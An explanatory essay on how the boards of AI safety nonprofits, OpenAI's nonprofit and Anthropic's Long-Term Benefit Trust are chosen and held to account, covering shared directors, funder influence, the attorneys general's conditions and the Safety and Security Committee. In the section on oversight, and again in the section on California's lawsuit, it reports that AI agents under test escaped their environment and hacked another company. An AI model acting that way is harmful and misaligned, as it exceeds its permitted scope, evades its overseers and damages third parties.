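In Karnofsky's experience, such boards either meddle in everything or approve whatever the chief executive proposes. He thinks they should leave most decisions to the chief executive and concentrate on a few they should never delegate. They should judge the chief executive's performance and decide who joins or leaves the board. They should also examine any step that would reduce the board's powers or that a future chief executive could not undo. His examples are a decision that raises the chance of running out of money by ten percentage points, or a transfer of a third of the nonprofit's valuable assets to a body the board does not control.

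The best test of a director, on this view, is whether they would get the chief executive replaced when the mission required it, and only then. Nonprofits often look instead for famous people, who may have little time and no desire for conflict, or for people who can raise money. But Karnofsky thinks a major funder who cares a great deal about the mission could be a good director.

He also recommends a few modest practices. One director should talk to employees in confidence, since they know far more than the board but often find its members unapproachable. Every meeting should include time without staff in the room, because a director who has to ask for it seems to have a complaint. The board should review the chief executive regularly.

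The hours reported in tax returns fit his description. According to Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC's 2024 filing listed 15 minutes a week, or 13 hours a year, for each of its four directors. MIRI reported an hour a week for one director, Edwin Evans. These are rough estimates. An experienced director can learn a lot about a small organization in 13 hours, but probably not enough to notice a slow change in its research.

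Karnofsky names no organizations, so readers cannot check his examples. He also assumes that a board is self-perpetuating, although outsiders can have the power to remove directors. His remedies would improve how directors behave without changing who chooses them. A board that has stopped paying attention is unlikely to adopt these remedies on its own.

### Replies from people who run and fund nonprofits

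In *Who sets my org's agenda?*, the head of ALTER, a small nonprofit, describes board oversight from the chief executive's side. ALTER's directors had reviewed the next year's plans and offered useful comments, but nearly all the strategy still came from the chief executive they were supervising. They had not discussed whether the new priorities risked mission drift. Karnofsky would approve of some of this restraint, but a board that only reacts to each year's plan could easily miss gradual drift.

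On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay *Nonprofit boards are weird* disputed that the board is the only check on a chief executive, arguing that large funders of small organizations have enormous power and often investigate them thoroughly. The commenter added that many nonprofits begin as one person's project, so dismissing the founder may leave an organization that barely functions and soon closes. In those cases the board's real job may be to close the nonprofit when its donors would want that, and to make sure the remaining money goes somewhere sensible. But the chief executive, not the donors, has usually picked the directors.

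This reply explains why a sensible board might almost never dismiss a founder. It is less convincing as a general account of what boards are for, because directors owe their duty to the organization's purpose, which may differ from what current donors want. Funders can stop paying for good work that no longer interests them, as well as for bad work.

Others want directors from outside the field. Many AI safety nonprofits draw money and staff from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a discussion of *Open board recruitment should be a norm*, an academic with no ties to the movement's organizations argued that outside directors would reduce perceived conflicts of interest and bring experience from larger nonprofits. Advertising a seat would also widen the pool beyond the directors' friends. But an outsider may be unable to tell good AI safety research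 from bad, and so may rely even more on the chief executive.

### Shared directors

These nonprofits have often solved that difficulty by putting people from one on the board of another. Christiano was a director of Redwood until June 2023, and Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, is now a director of ARC. Karnofsky was on both boards in 2022. Gleave, a METR director, is chief executive of FAR.AI, another AI safety research group.

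Staff and officers move between the organizations too. ARC and METR had the same treasurer, Kyle Scott, in 2024. Ajeya Cotra, who left Redwood's board that August, now works at METR, and so does Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist at the time, according to METR. Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing, and used to be its technical lead.

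A director who runs a similar organization can judge the research, knows what good staff are paid and will probably hear if they are unhappy. Shlegeris may therefore accomplish more in a few hours on ARC's board than a famous outsider would in fifty. But he may find it awkward to criticize Christiano, who once sat on the board that supervised Redwood. The two may never have supervised each other at the same time, since Shlegeris was not among ARC's directors in 2022, but if they did, each had a personal reason to go easy on the other.

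Shared directors also make the organizations more likely to make the same mistakes. If one board decides a line of research is hopeless, its members can bring that belief to another board without anyone there testing it. A donor who supports three of these groups to spread the risk may get less protection than three independent groups would give. The same would be true of a founder who relied on three evangelical bodies that drew on the same churches.

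Personal ties create a more specific problem for a group that evaluates companies. ARC tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, according to Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits. Give Freely lists Karnofsky among ARC's directors in 2022, and he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anyone relying on the test results would want to know this, though it does not show that the tests were lenient. METR, which took over this work, now has a policy of reducing such conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies.

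### How funders influence a board from outside

Funders sometimes hold board seats. Karnofsky was an ARC director while he helped run Open Philanthropy, whose partner foundation, Good Ventures, gave ARC $1.25 million. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists Evans among MIRI's largest donors, the people and organizations that have each given at least $500,000. A large donor can still count as an independent director on a tax return, because the definition mainly excludes people the organization pays or does business with.

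A funder can influence a nonprofit without a board seat, however. Suppose Larkmoor spends $4 million a year, of which one foundation provides $3 million, and has $2 million in reserve. If the foundation doesn't renew its grant and Larkmoor keeps spending at the same rate, the reserve will run out in eight months. The foundation can't vote on Larkmoor's budget, but the director who writes it will think hard about what the foundation likes. The judge who serves as protector could veto a change of purpose that the foundation wanted, but would have no way to replace the grant if the foundation ended it.

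Most of this influence leaves no record, because a chief executive may avoid proposing a project that a funder would dislike. The church colleges that loosened ties to their churches to qualify for Carnegie pensions are a clearer case of influence through funding, since Carnegie's foundation had no seats on their boards.

Restrictions on a gift are easier to see. The charity Founders Pledge gave ARC $1,846,000 for its evaluations team, according to Cause IQ. ARC's directors could decline the money, but they could not accept it and spend it on theoretical research. A donor who funds one team can make it grow faster than the rest of the nonprofit, even if the directors would have divided the money differently.

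Savings and a wide range of donors both reduce a funder's influence over a nonprofit. At the end of 2024, MIRI and Redwood each had net assets worth more than two years of current spending. MIRI spent $6.5 million that year but received only about $596,000 in contributions. It had previously depended more on one source. By July 2022, it had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, compared with nearly $900,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

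METR's net assets would have covered only about eight months of spending. But it has many supporters, including foundations, individuals and a British government institute, so losing one would probably harm METR less than losing a supporter would harm Larkmoor.

METR also limits who may donate. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and these donations made up less than half its funding. She conceded that METR was not immune from conflicting incentives. METR no longer accepts donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction.

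The companies still give METR free use of their models, which it needs for its research. A company that disliked a report could withdraw that access, so METR depends on the companies it evaluates even though it takes none of their money. Different directors could not do much about this, and a law or contract guaranteeing access would help more.

### Changes of board, form and method

METR began as a project inside ARC and became a separate nonprofit around the end of 2023. ARC's directors gave up control of a team that had tested some of the most advanced AI models. Karnofsky argues in his essay that directors should examine a large transfer of this kind themselves, since they can't undo it by hiring a new chief executive. METR's surplus for 2024 equaled its net assets at the end of the year, so it had apparently started the year with no net assets. ARC's only grant that year was for $4.5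 million, the same size as the largest grant METR received, so ARC was probably passing on money for the project.

The split between ARC and METR seems to have suited both kinds of work. ARC could concentrate on theory, while METR could adopt rules about donors and conflicts of interest that suit an evaluator but might seem excessive to a theory group. METR also got its own board, although its members came from the same small field.

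Redwood kept its legal form but lost three directors in 14 months. Christiano left in June 2023, Karnofsky that November and Cotra in August 2024. The organization also shrank, and its spending fell from $12.6 million in 2023 to $2.9 million in 2024. The filings contain no reasons for the departures and nothing connecting them with the cuts, but they show how quickly the makeup of a small board can change. In the turnover model, chance also moved a three-seat board further than a nine-seat one.

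MIRI's methods have changed more than its board has. Its mission was once to make AI systems safer by developing formal tools for designing and analyzing them. Its 2024 tax return describes research in support of AI regulation and work to explain the danger to policymakers and the public. One of its publications that year was about how to verify international agreements on AI development.

Whether this was drift depends on which statement of the mission one uses. Judged by the statement about formal tools, MIRI had moved a long way. But the purpose in its tax return is to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact, and it expressly includes raising awareness and giving advice. If MIRI's leaders thought that theory would not be ready in time, continuing with it out of loyalty would have served that purpose badly. A protector with a veto over changes of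 purpose could not have used it, because the shift fell within that purpose. Yudkowsky could still say what he wanted as a founder, but as chair he was also helping to decide whether MIRI was being faithful to it.

### The case for a simple board

Karnofsky thinks a new nonprofit with three employees should not spend much effort on building a great board. He suggests asking what would happen if the directors ignored the organization. If the worst result is that a modest budget is badly spent, two or three directors are enough, but they should be people the founder trusts to dismiss him or her if necessary, not just loyal friends.

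More elaborate rules have serious drawbacks for a young organization. If Larkmoor had three staff, a university would have little reason to choose carefully when appointing trustees to its board, and paying a protector, a lawyer and an outside reviewer might cost as much as hiring another researcher. Giving members a vote would be even riskier, since a few dozen people could join and take over. The founder also doesn't yet know which research will work, so a rule that fixed Larkmoor's methods in its first year might make a mistake hard to correct.

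Funders provide some supervision early on because the organization has to persuade them again every year or two. Their influence weakens as the organization builds up savings. Once it can afford to ignore them, it has more need of a good board, but it may still have the one its founder put together in the first month.

A nonprofit's budget is a poor guide to when that board stops being adequate. METR spent about $8 million in 2024, which is small for a museum or a hospital, but governments and companies use its findings to judge whether AI systems are dangerous. A misleading report could do much more harm than wasting the whole $8 million. The answer to Karnofsky's question is therefore different for METR than for a young group that publishes theory, even if the two have the same number of staff.

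Directors may be reluctant to give up seats when that time comes, so the founder could settle the matter in Larkmoor's first articles. These could provide for a board of three until the institute begins assessing companies or spends more than $2 million in a year. The university and the researchers would then gain the right to fill seats, and the original directors could not repeal the clause without the judge's consent. The founder would need only one outsider's help in the first year, and the judge would have almost nothing to do until the institute grew.

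## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the attorneys general's conditions

Larkmoor's first articles would open its board to outsiders once the institute grew or began assessing companies. OpenAI's directors still choose their own successors, despite the organization's enormous growth. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a small research nonprofit. By December 2026 the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controlled the company behind ChatGPT and was the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

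### The board before 2023

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the board's first co-chairs, and Musk left in 2018.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $30 million over three years, which came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. He and one other director were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy said it expected more benefit from this partnership than from the money, since OpenAI had other wealthy backers.

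The seat seems to have been part of a bargain over one grant, and there is no public sign that Open Philanthropy gained a lasting right to fill it as a designator. Karnofsky left in 2021. Later that year the board elected Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, but the choice belonged to the directors. A funder that wants a permanent say in who sits on a board needs that right written into the bylaws before it pays.

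In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn from it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, told the attorneys general that the nonprofit had full management control of the subsidiary. Investors could put in billions of dollars without gaining a vote on who ran the company.

At the start of 2023 the nonprofit had nine directors. Three left between March and July, and according to later press accounts the other six could not agree on replacements. No outside body had the right to fill the empty seats. The vacancies proved important because they reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four.

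### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Toner; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Their announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave almost no detail. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as board chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard of the decision only minutes before the public did.

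By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

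Neither the employees nor Microsoft had any legal power to remove a director. The four directors could have refused to leave, but most of OpenAI's value lay in its staff, who could have moved to Microsoft within days. The Hershey trustees never had this problem, because the company would have kept its factories if its managers had left. A board that controls a company like OpenAI can dismiss the chief executive only if enough of the staff will work for his successor, or if the directors are willing to lose the company to remove him.

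It is less clear that the outcome set back the mission. Many employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, because his departure put at risk a deal in which they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. They also had a fair complaint, since nobody had told them what he had done. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion after a breakdown in trust, that worries about product safety had not caused the decision, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full review.

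Karnofsky judges directors by whether they would get the chief executive replaced when the mission required it. Four OpenAI directors were willing to try, but they had prepared badly. They had not settled on a successor, and OpenAI had two interim chief executives in under a week. Directors with a clear public explanation and a respected replacement might have persuaded enough of the staff to stay. So although the episode is strong evidence that votes alone were not enough, it is only weak evidence that a better-prepared board would also have failed.

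Even the settlement followed the self-perpetuating rule. Only sitting directors could elect new ones, so the departing directors had to agree on their replacements.

### How the attorneys general gained leverage

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would run itself, and the nonprofit would take a minority stake and give money to health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also investigating. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

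When the final restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Attorneys General Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object in return for commitments. Neither had publicly intervened when control of OpenAI's board changed in 2023, but the restructuring was a single, visible event, and OpenAI badly wanted to avoid a court fight with them over it. Jennings hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

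Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first proposal but a significant downgrade from the old structure. The nonprofit kept control over safety decisions and who sits on the company's board, but it gave up managing the company. That change also ended an earlier promise that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI.

### The agreement, clause by clause

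The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27 sets out the commitments most fully. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The clauses relevant to control are as follows.

| Clause | Type | Who holds the power | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the company's directors | Appointment | The nonprofit's board | Most of its members are also the company's directors |
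| Consent to changes in the company's mission, ownership and voting rights | Veto | The nonprofit's board | It can simply consent |
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | Review (sets a standard) | No named reviewer | No public definition of a safety decision |
| Halting the release of a model | Veto | The Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board picks its members |
| Committee chair may not be a company director | Appointment (limits who is eligible) | The nonprofit's board | It still picks the chair |
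| Second nonprofit-only director within a year | Appointment (limits who is eligible) | The nonprofit's board | It still picks the director |
| Public report at least once a year | Review | The company, reporting on itself | No penalty for a poor report |
| 21 days' warning of major changes | Notice | The attorney general receives it | No right to refuse |

Only the nonprofit holds a special class of shares, called Class N, which lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. No one else can appoint directors, but Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

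That would have been difficult when the deal closed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit then owned 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors 47 percent. If every share had one vote, shareholders other than the nonprofit would have needed Microsoft's support and nine-tenths of their combined votes to reach two-thirds. Bracy (2026) pointed out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board through Class N. It would still appoint every director, but the other shareholders could remove some of them much more easily.

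The consent rights are well drafted. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its mission, sell material assets, create most kinds of shares that vote on directors, or weaken the Class N shares. The company therefore cannot abolish the veto and then change the mission, which Larkmoor's directors could do. The nonprofit's directors can still end the veto, because the memorandum lets them decide whether to give up the Class N shares.

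On most questions, the company's directors can weigh the mission against profit. On safety and security questions, the mission-only rule in the company's charter lets them consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. Nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly which questions count as safety and security questions. For example, releasing a model in March instead of June is a commercial decision, but it is also a safety decision if the extra three months would have gone into testing.

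### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees safety across all of OpenAI. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release" of a model, even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything the directors regularly see. This access keeps the committee from learning of decisions too late, as many veto holders do.

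The full extent of the committee's authority is hard to determine because it rests partly on a September 2024 resolution of the nonprofit's board and partly on a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and OpenAI has published neither. Under the memorandum, the committee keeps its power to halt releases, so abolishing that power would break the agreement. To make other material changes to the committee's authority, the nonprofit only has to tell California's attorney general in advance. The nonprofit's directors, most of whom are also directors of the company, decide who serves on the committee.

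### What the attorney general can do

The 21-day notice covers a change in the company's control or mission, any material weakening of the Class N shares, and a move of either headquarters out of California. A notice that leaves out important facts does not count. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the plan at the nonprofit's expense, which helps an office with few specialists of its own. He cannot veto the plan, but he could ask a court to stop the directors if he thought they were breaching their duties.

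That list does not include a change to the nonprofit's own mission. The memorandum says only that the mission will stay the same "as of the Recapitalization". The omission probably matters less than it seems, because the company's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and changing the company's would require notice.

California's agreement with OpenAI ends only if both sides agree in writing. OpenAI can't end it alone, but a future attorney general could release it from the agreement, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general rescinded the 2002 Hershey agreement after a year. The California agreement applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so outside critics would probably struggle to enforce it.

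The attorneys general restricted where two of the nonprofit's directors may serve but left the board to choose all of its own members, so every appointment and veto in the agreement depends on that board's judgment. They could have asked for a seat filled by an outsider, such as a university or a court, or for advance notice of new directors, as Pennsylvania obtained from the Hershey Trust.

### The same people on two boards

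When the restructuring closed, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI chose this overlap deliberately, saying it avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI calls the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

There is a reasonable case for the overlap. Directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is building and who would leave if they dismissed the chief executive. The directors of 2023 might have done better with closer ties to the staff and investors. Without seats on the company's board, the nonprofit's directors could also end up only reading reports about decisions that others had already made.

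The nonprofit's consent rights are meant to stop the company's board when it puts profit ahead of the mission, but a director who sits on both boards and has just voted for a sale on the company's is unlikely to veto it on the nonprofit's. The agreement addresses this conflict with annual training on the two sets of duties. Not For Private Gain (2026) asks the company to explain how its directors handle the conflict and to say whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer.

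The nonprofit's finances could also sway directors who serve only on its board. Most of its wealth is in the company's shares, and it will receive many more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. A director who wants to use that money to cure diseases might be reluctant to delay a profitable model. The mission-only rule should prevent this, since the nonprofit is one of the stockholders whose financial interests directors must ignore, but it will be hard to tell whether directors have followed the rule.

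The agreement also requires most of the company's directors to be independent, and lets the company's board decide who qualifies. In July 2026 OpenAI added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince. According to Not For Private Gain, each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the agreement, adds that Altman and D'Angelo held personal stakes in the chipmaker Cerebras when it signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and calls such deals self-dealing. The stakes are a good reason to ask who approved the contract and on what terms, but they don't show that the terms were bad for OpenAI.

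### Paul Christiano's appointment

On September 9, 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the Safety and Security Committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He kept his post as an adviser to the federal body for AI testing, but will stay out of its work on OpenAI and its evaluations of any company's models.

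In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behavior they can verify.

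The *Report Card* gives OpenAI credit for meeting the minimum but suspects a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The two agreements also differ slightly in wording. California's requires one "current" director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean that someone had to leave the company's board. Delaware's requires only that two nonprofit directors not serve on the company's board. Appointing a newcomer clearly satisfies Delaware's version, and the *Report Card* treats California's as satisfied too.

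The nonprofit's board now has eleven members, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. If everyone votes and a simple majority decides, Kolter and Christiano can change the result only when the other nine split five to four. They probably have more influence on the committee. OpenAI named four people to it in September 2024, including Kolter, and if the other three still serve, he and Christiano need just one of them for a majority.

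Christiano's appointment shows that a self-perpetuating board can choose a critic, at least when two attorneys general have set it a deadline. But the rule under which he was appointed would also let his colleagues replace him with someone who doesn't share his worries, as long as that person stayed off the company's board.

### The first year of oversight

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee, but he was under oath, and two formal requests are more than many protectors ever make. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the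 committee was worried about. The lack of pushback he described could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the requests caused it little inconvenience.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked into another company. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether the committee had known about earlier warning signs or had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. A power to halt releases might not have helped, because the models involved had not been released, but the committee's broader authority over safety practices could have helped if someone had told the committee in time.

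Its members are all part-time directors, and they may have little help. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. By September 2026 the nonprofit had hired people to run its grant programs, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit doesn't have to do, but his description left out its committee's power to stop the company from releasing a model.

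Employees are another source of information, and Karnofsky would have at least one director talk to them in confidence. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they appealed directly to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right about the effect, the committee will hear less from the people most likely to notice a problem.

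Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in September 2026. It rated five as met and another eight as presumably met, the latter mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Those eight ratings are better evidence of how little OpenAI has published than of whether it has complied. The coalition judged three commitments potentially broken: the mission-only rule, the supply of resources to the nonprofit, and the independence of the company's directors. The rest were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition opposed the restructuring from the start, so its doubts are unsurprising, but it also credited OpenAI with Kolter's two delays and with good early hires.

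### The missing report and the changed wording

OpenAI's annual report should fill some of these gaps. The company had not published one by September 2026 and appears not to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The agreement requires public reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so whether the report is late depends on how one reads that requirement.

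The clause is stricter than Delaware's default for public benefit corporations, which is a statement to shareholders every two years. It is still a weak review of the mission, because the company writes the report itself. Ebrahim (2026), a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, points out that the company's board decides what to include. Under the memorandum, the reports are to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", wording that presupposes progress. The Templeton Foundation's auditors, by contrast, can find that its grants failed the founder's test.

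The mission is also difficult to check. Lévesque (2026) notes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. OpenAI's Charter, which the company had to adopt as its guiding principles, is more specific. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and will help it instead. A reviewer could at least ask how OpenAI has prepared to do this. *Not For Private Gain* notes that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it does not legally bind the company.

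Critics have paid more attention to the nonprofit's 2024 tax return, which became public in November 2025 and left out the word "safely", which had appeared in its earlier mission statements (Fortune, 2026). The legal mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and the agreement kept that text in place, so the *Report Card* goes too far when it says that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Not For Private Gain, which is not a lenient judge, rated this commitment as met. The new summary may still show how OpenAI's leaders prefer to describe their purpose, and such a change can be the start of drift from the mission.

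### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company over the July incident. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of misleading the public about safety and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Under the 2025 agreement, OpenAI had promised his office regular meetings and timely information about its operations.

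Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which also apply to companies with no charitable purpose. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Under charity law, he would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties, which is much harder when nobody outside knows what the committee was told. If Bonta wins, OpenAI may have to test its models differently, but the same eleven directors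 could remain in office and choose their successors.

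## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

At OpenAI, the nonprofit's directors elect one another and also choose the company's board. At Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose four of the company's seven directors. Anthropic is a business with shareholders, but the trust is a designator of the kind a nonprofit might use. The founders wanted one for a similar reason, so that investors alone would not decide who runs a company with a public mission. The trustees choose their own successors, however, so the trust is itself a self-perpetuating board.

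### A different kind of shareholder

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like the company OpenAI's nonprofit controls, and its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. When it announced the trust, Anthropic argued that this legal form was not enough, because AI could greatly harm or help people who have no contract with the company and so cannot bargain with it. A public benefit corporation's directors may consider those people's interests, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic meant the trust to be a shareholder that would act in the interests of people who aren't shareholders.

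Anthropic intended the trust for extreme events and did not expect it to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. The trust could, for instance, make sure that the company's leaders tested new models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to release them first. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the outside lawyers who drafted the design, reports the founders' belief that safety and commercial success go together. If the founders are right, the trust will rarely have much to do. It will matter most when safety and commercial success conflict, which is also when investors have the strongest reason to resist it.

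### How the trust works

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must see that Anthropic balances shareholders' financial interests against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trustee who wanted safety to override profit every time would go beyond that purpose. OpenAI's rule, as written, is stricter because only the mission counts in safety decisions.

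The trust has places for five voting trustees, none of whom may have a financial stake in Anthropic. They hold Class T shares, which let them elect and remove their portion of the directors. The company must also notify them before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives two examples from the company's charter: transferring a sufficiently capable AI model and transferring a majority of the shares.

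Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Morley and colleagues mention only a right to advance notice, so on their account trustees who disliked a plan would have to persuade the directors to vote it down, or replace enough directors in time.

The trustees are better informed than many protectors. They can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

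Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then, the trustees have filled vacancies themselves. Each serves a one-year term, so the others regularly reconsider whether that trustee should stay. This makes it easy to drop a trustee who has stopped paying attention, but also one who keeps disagreeing with the others. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, a newsletter article based on the final prospectus, reports that trustees can renew their terms without limit.

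Before choosing a new trustee, the existing trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The trustees choose most of the directors, the directors supervise the chief executive, and the chief executive has a say in who becomes a trustee. The trust's designers wanted the trustees and the company to work closely together, and the company's leaders may well know which candidates understand AI. But even without a veto, a chief executive can use consultation to steer a board toward agreeable people, which Dent thought was common at nonprofits.

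The trust gained its power in stages. At first it could choose one of the company's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised it a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven directors, and by Zinner's account the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. It also thought a young company worked best with few people to consult and needed more checks as its effects on society grew.

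### A majority with an empty seat

In early October 2026, the trust had the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's board, but its appointees were not a majority. According to loops, holders of ordinary shares had elected two directors, the chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Investors with preferred shares had elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

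The six remaining directors could therefore split three to three. Under the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The trust's directors could have outvoted the others if all four of their seats had been filled, but with one empty they would have lost any vote that split the board between the two groups, except perhaps one on Amodei's own position.

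Board votes probably seldom split so neatly, and directors chosen by the trust owe their duties to the company and need not vote together. A long search may also be worthwhile for a seat on the board of one of the world's most powerful AI companies. But five months is a long time to go without a majority that took years to reach. The trust could avoid such a gap by keeping a list of candidates ready, or by asking a departing director to stay until it had found a successor, unless a conflict of interest made that impossible.

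### What the share offering changed

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering closed on November 20, with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Companies that list their shares usually give up some control to new investors, which Anthropic wanted to limit. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the co-founders would get extra voting power for the first time, to help shield them from pressure by outside shareholders.

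Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26, lists five classes of common stock on its cover pages. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of them was for sale.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
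| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | General matters, with the other 49.9% | Yes |
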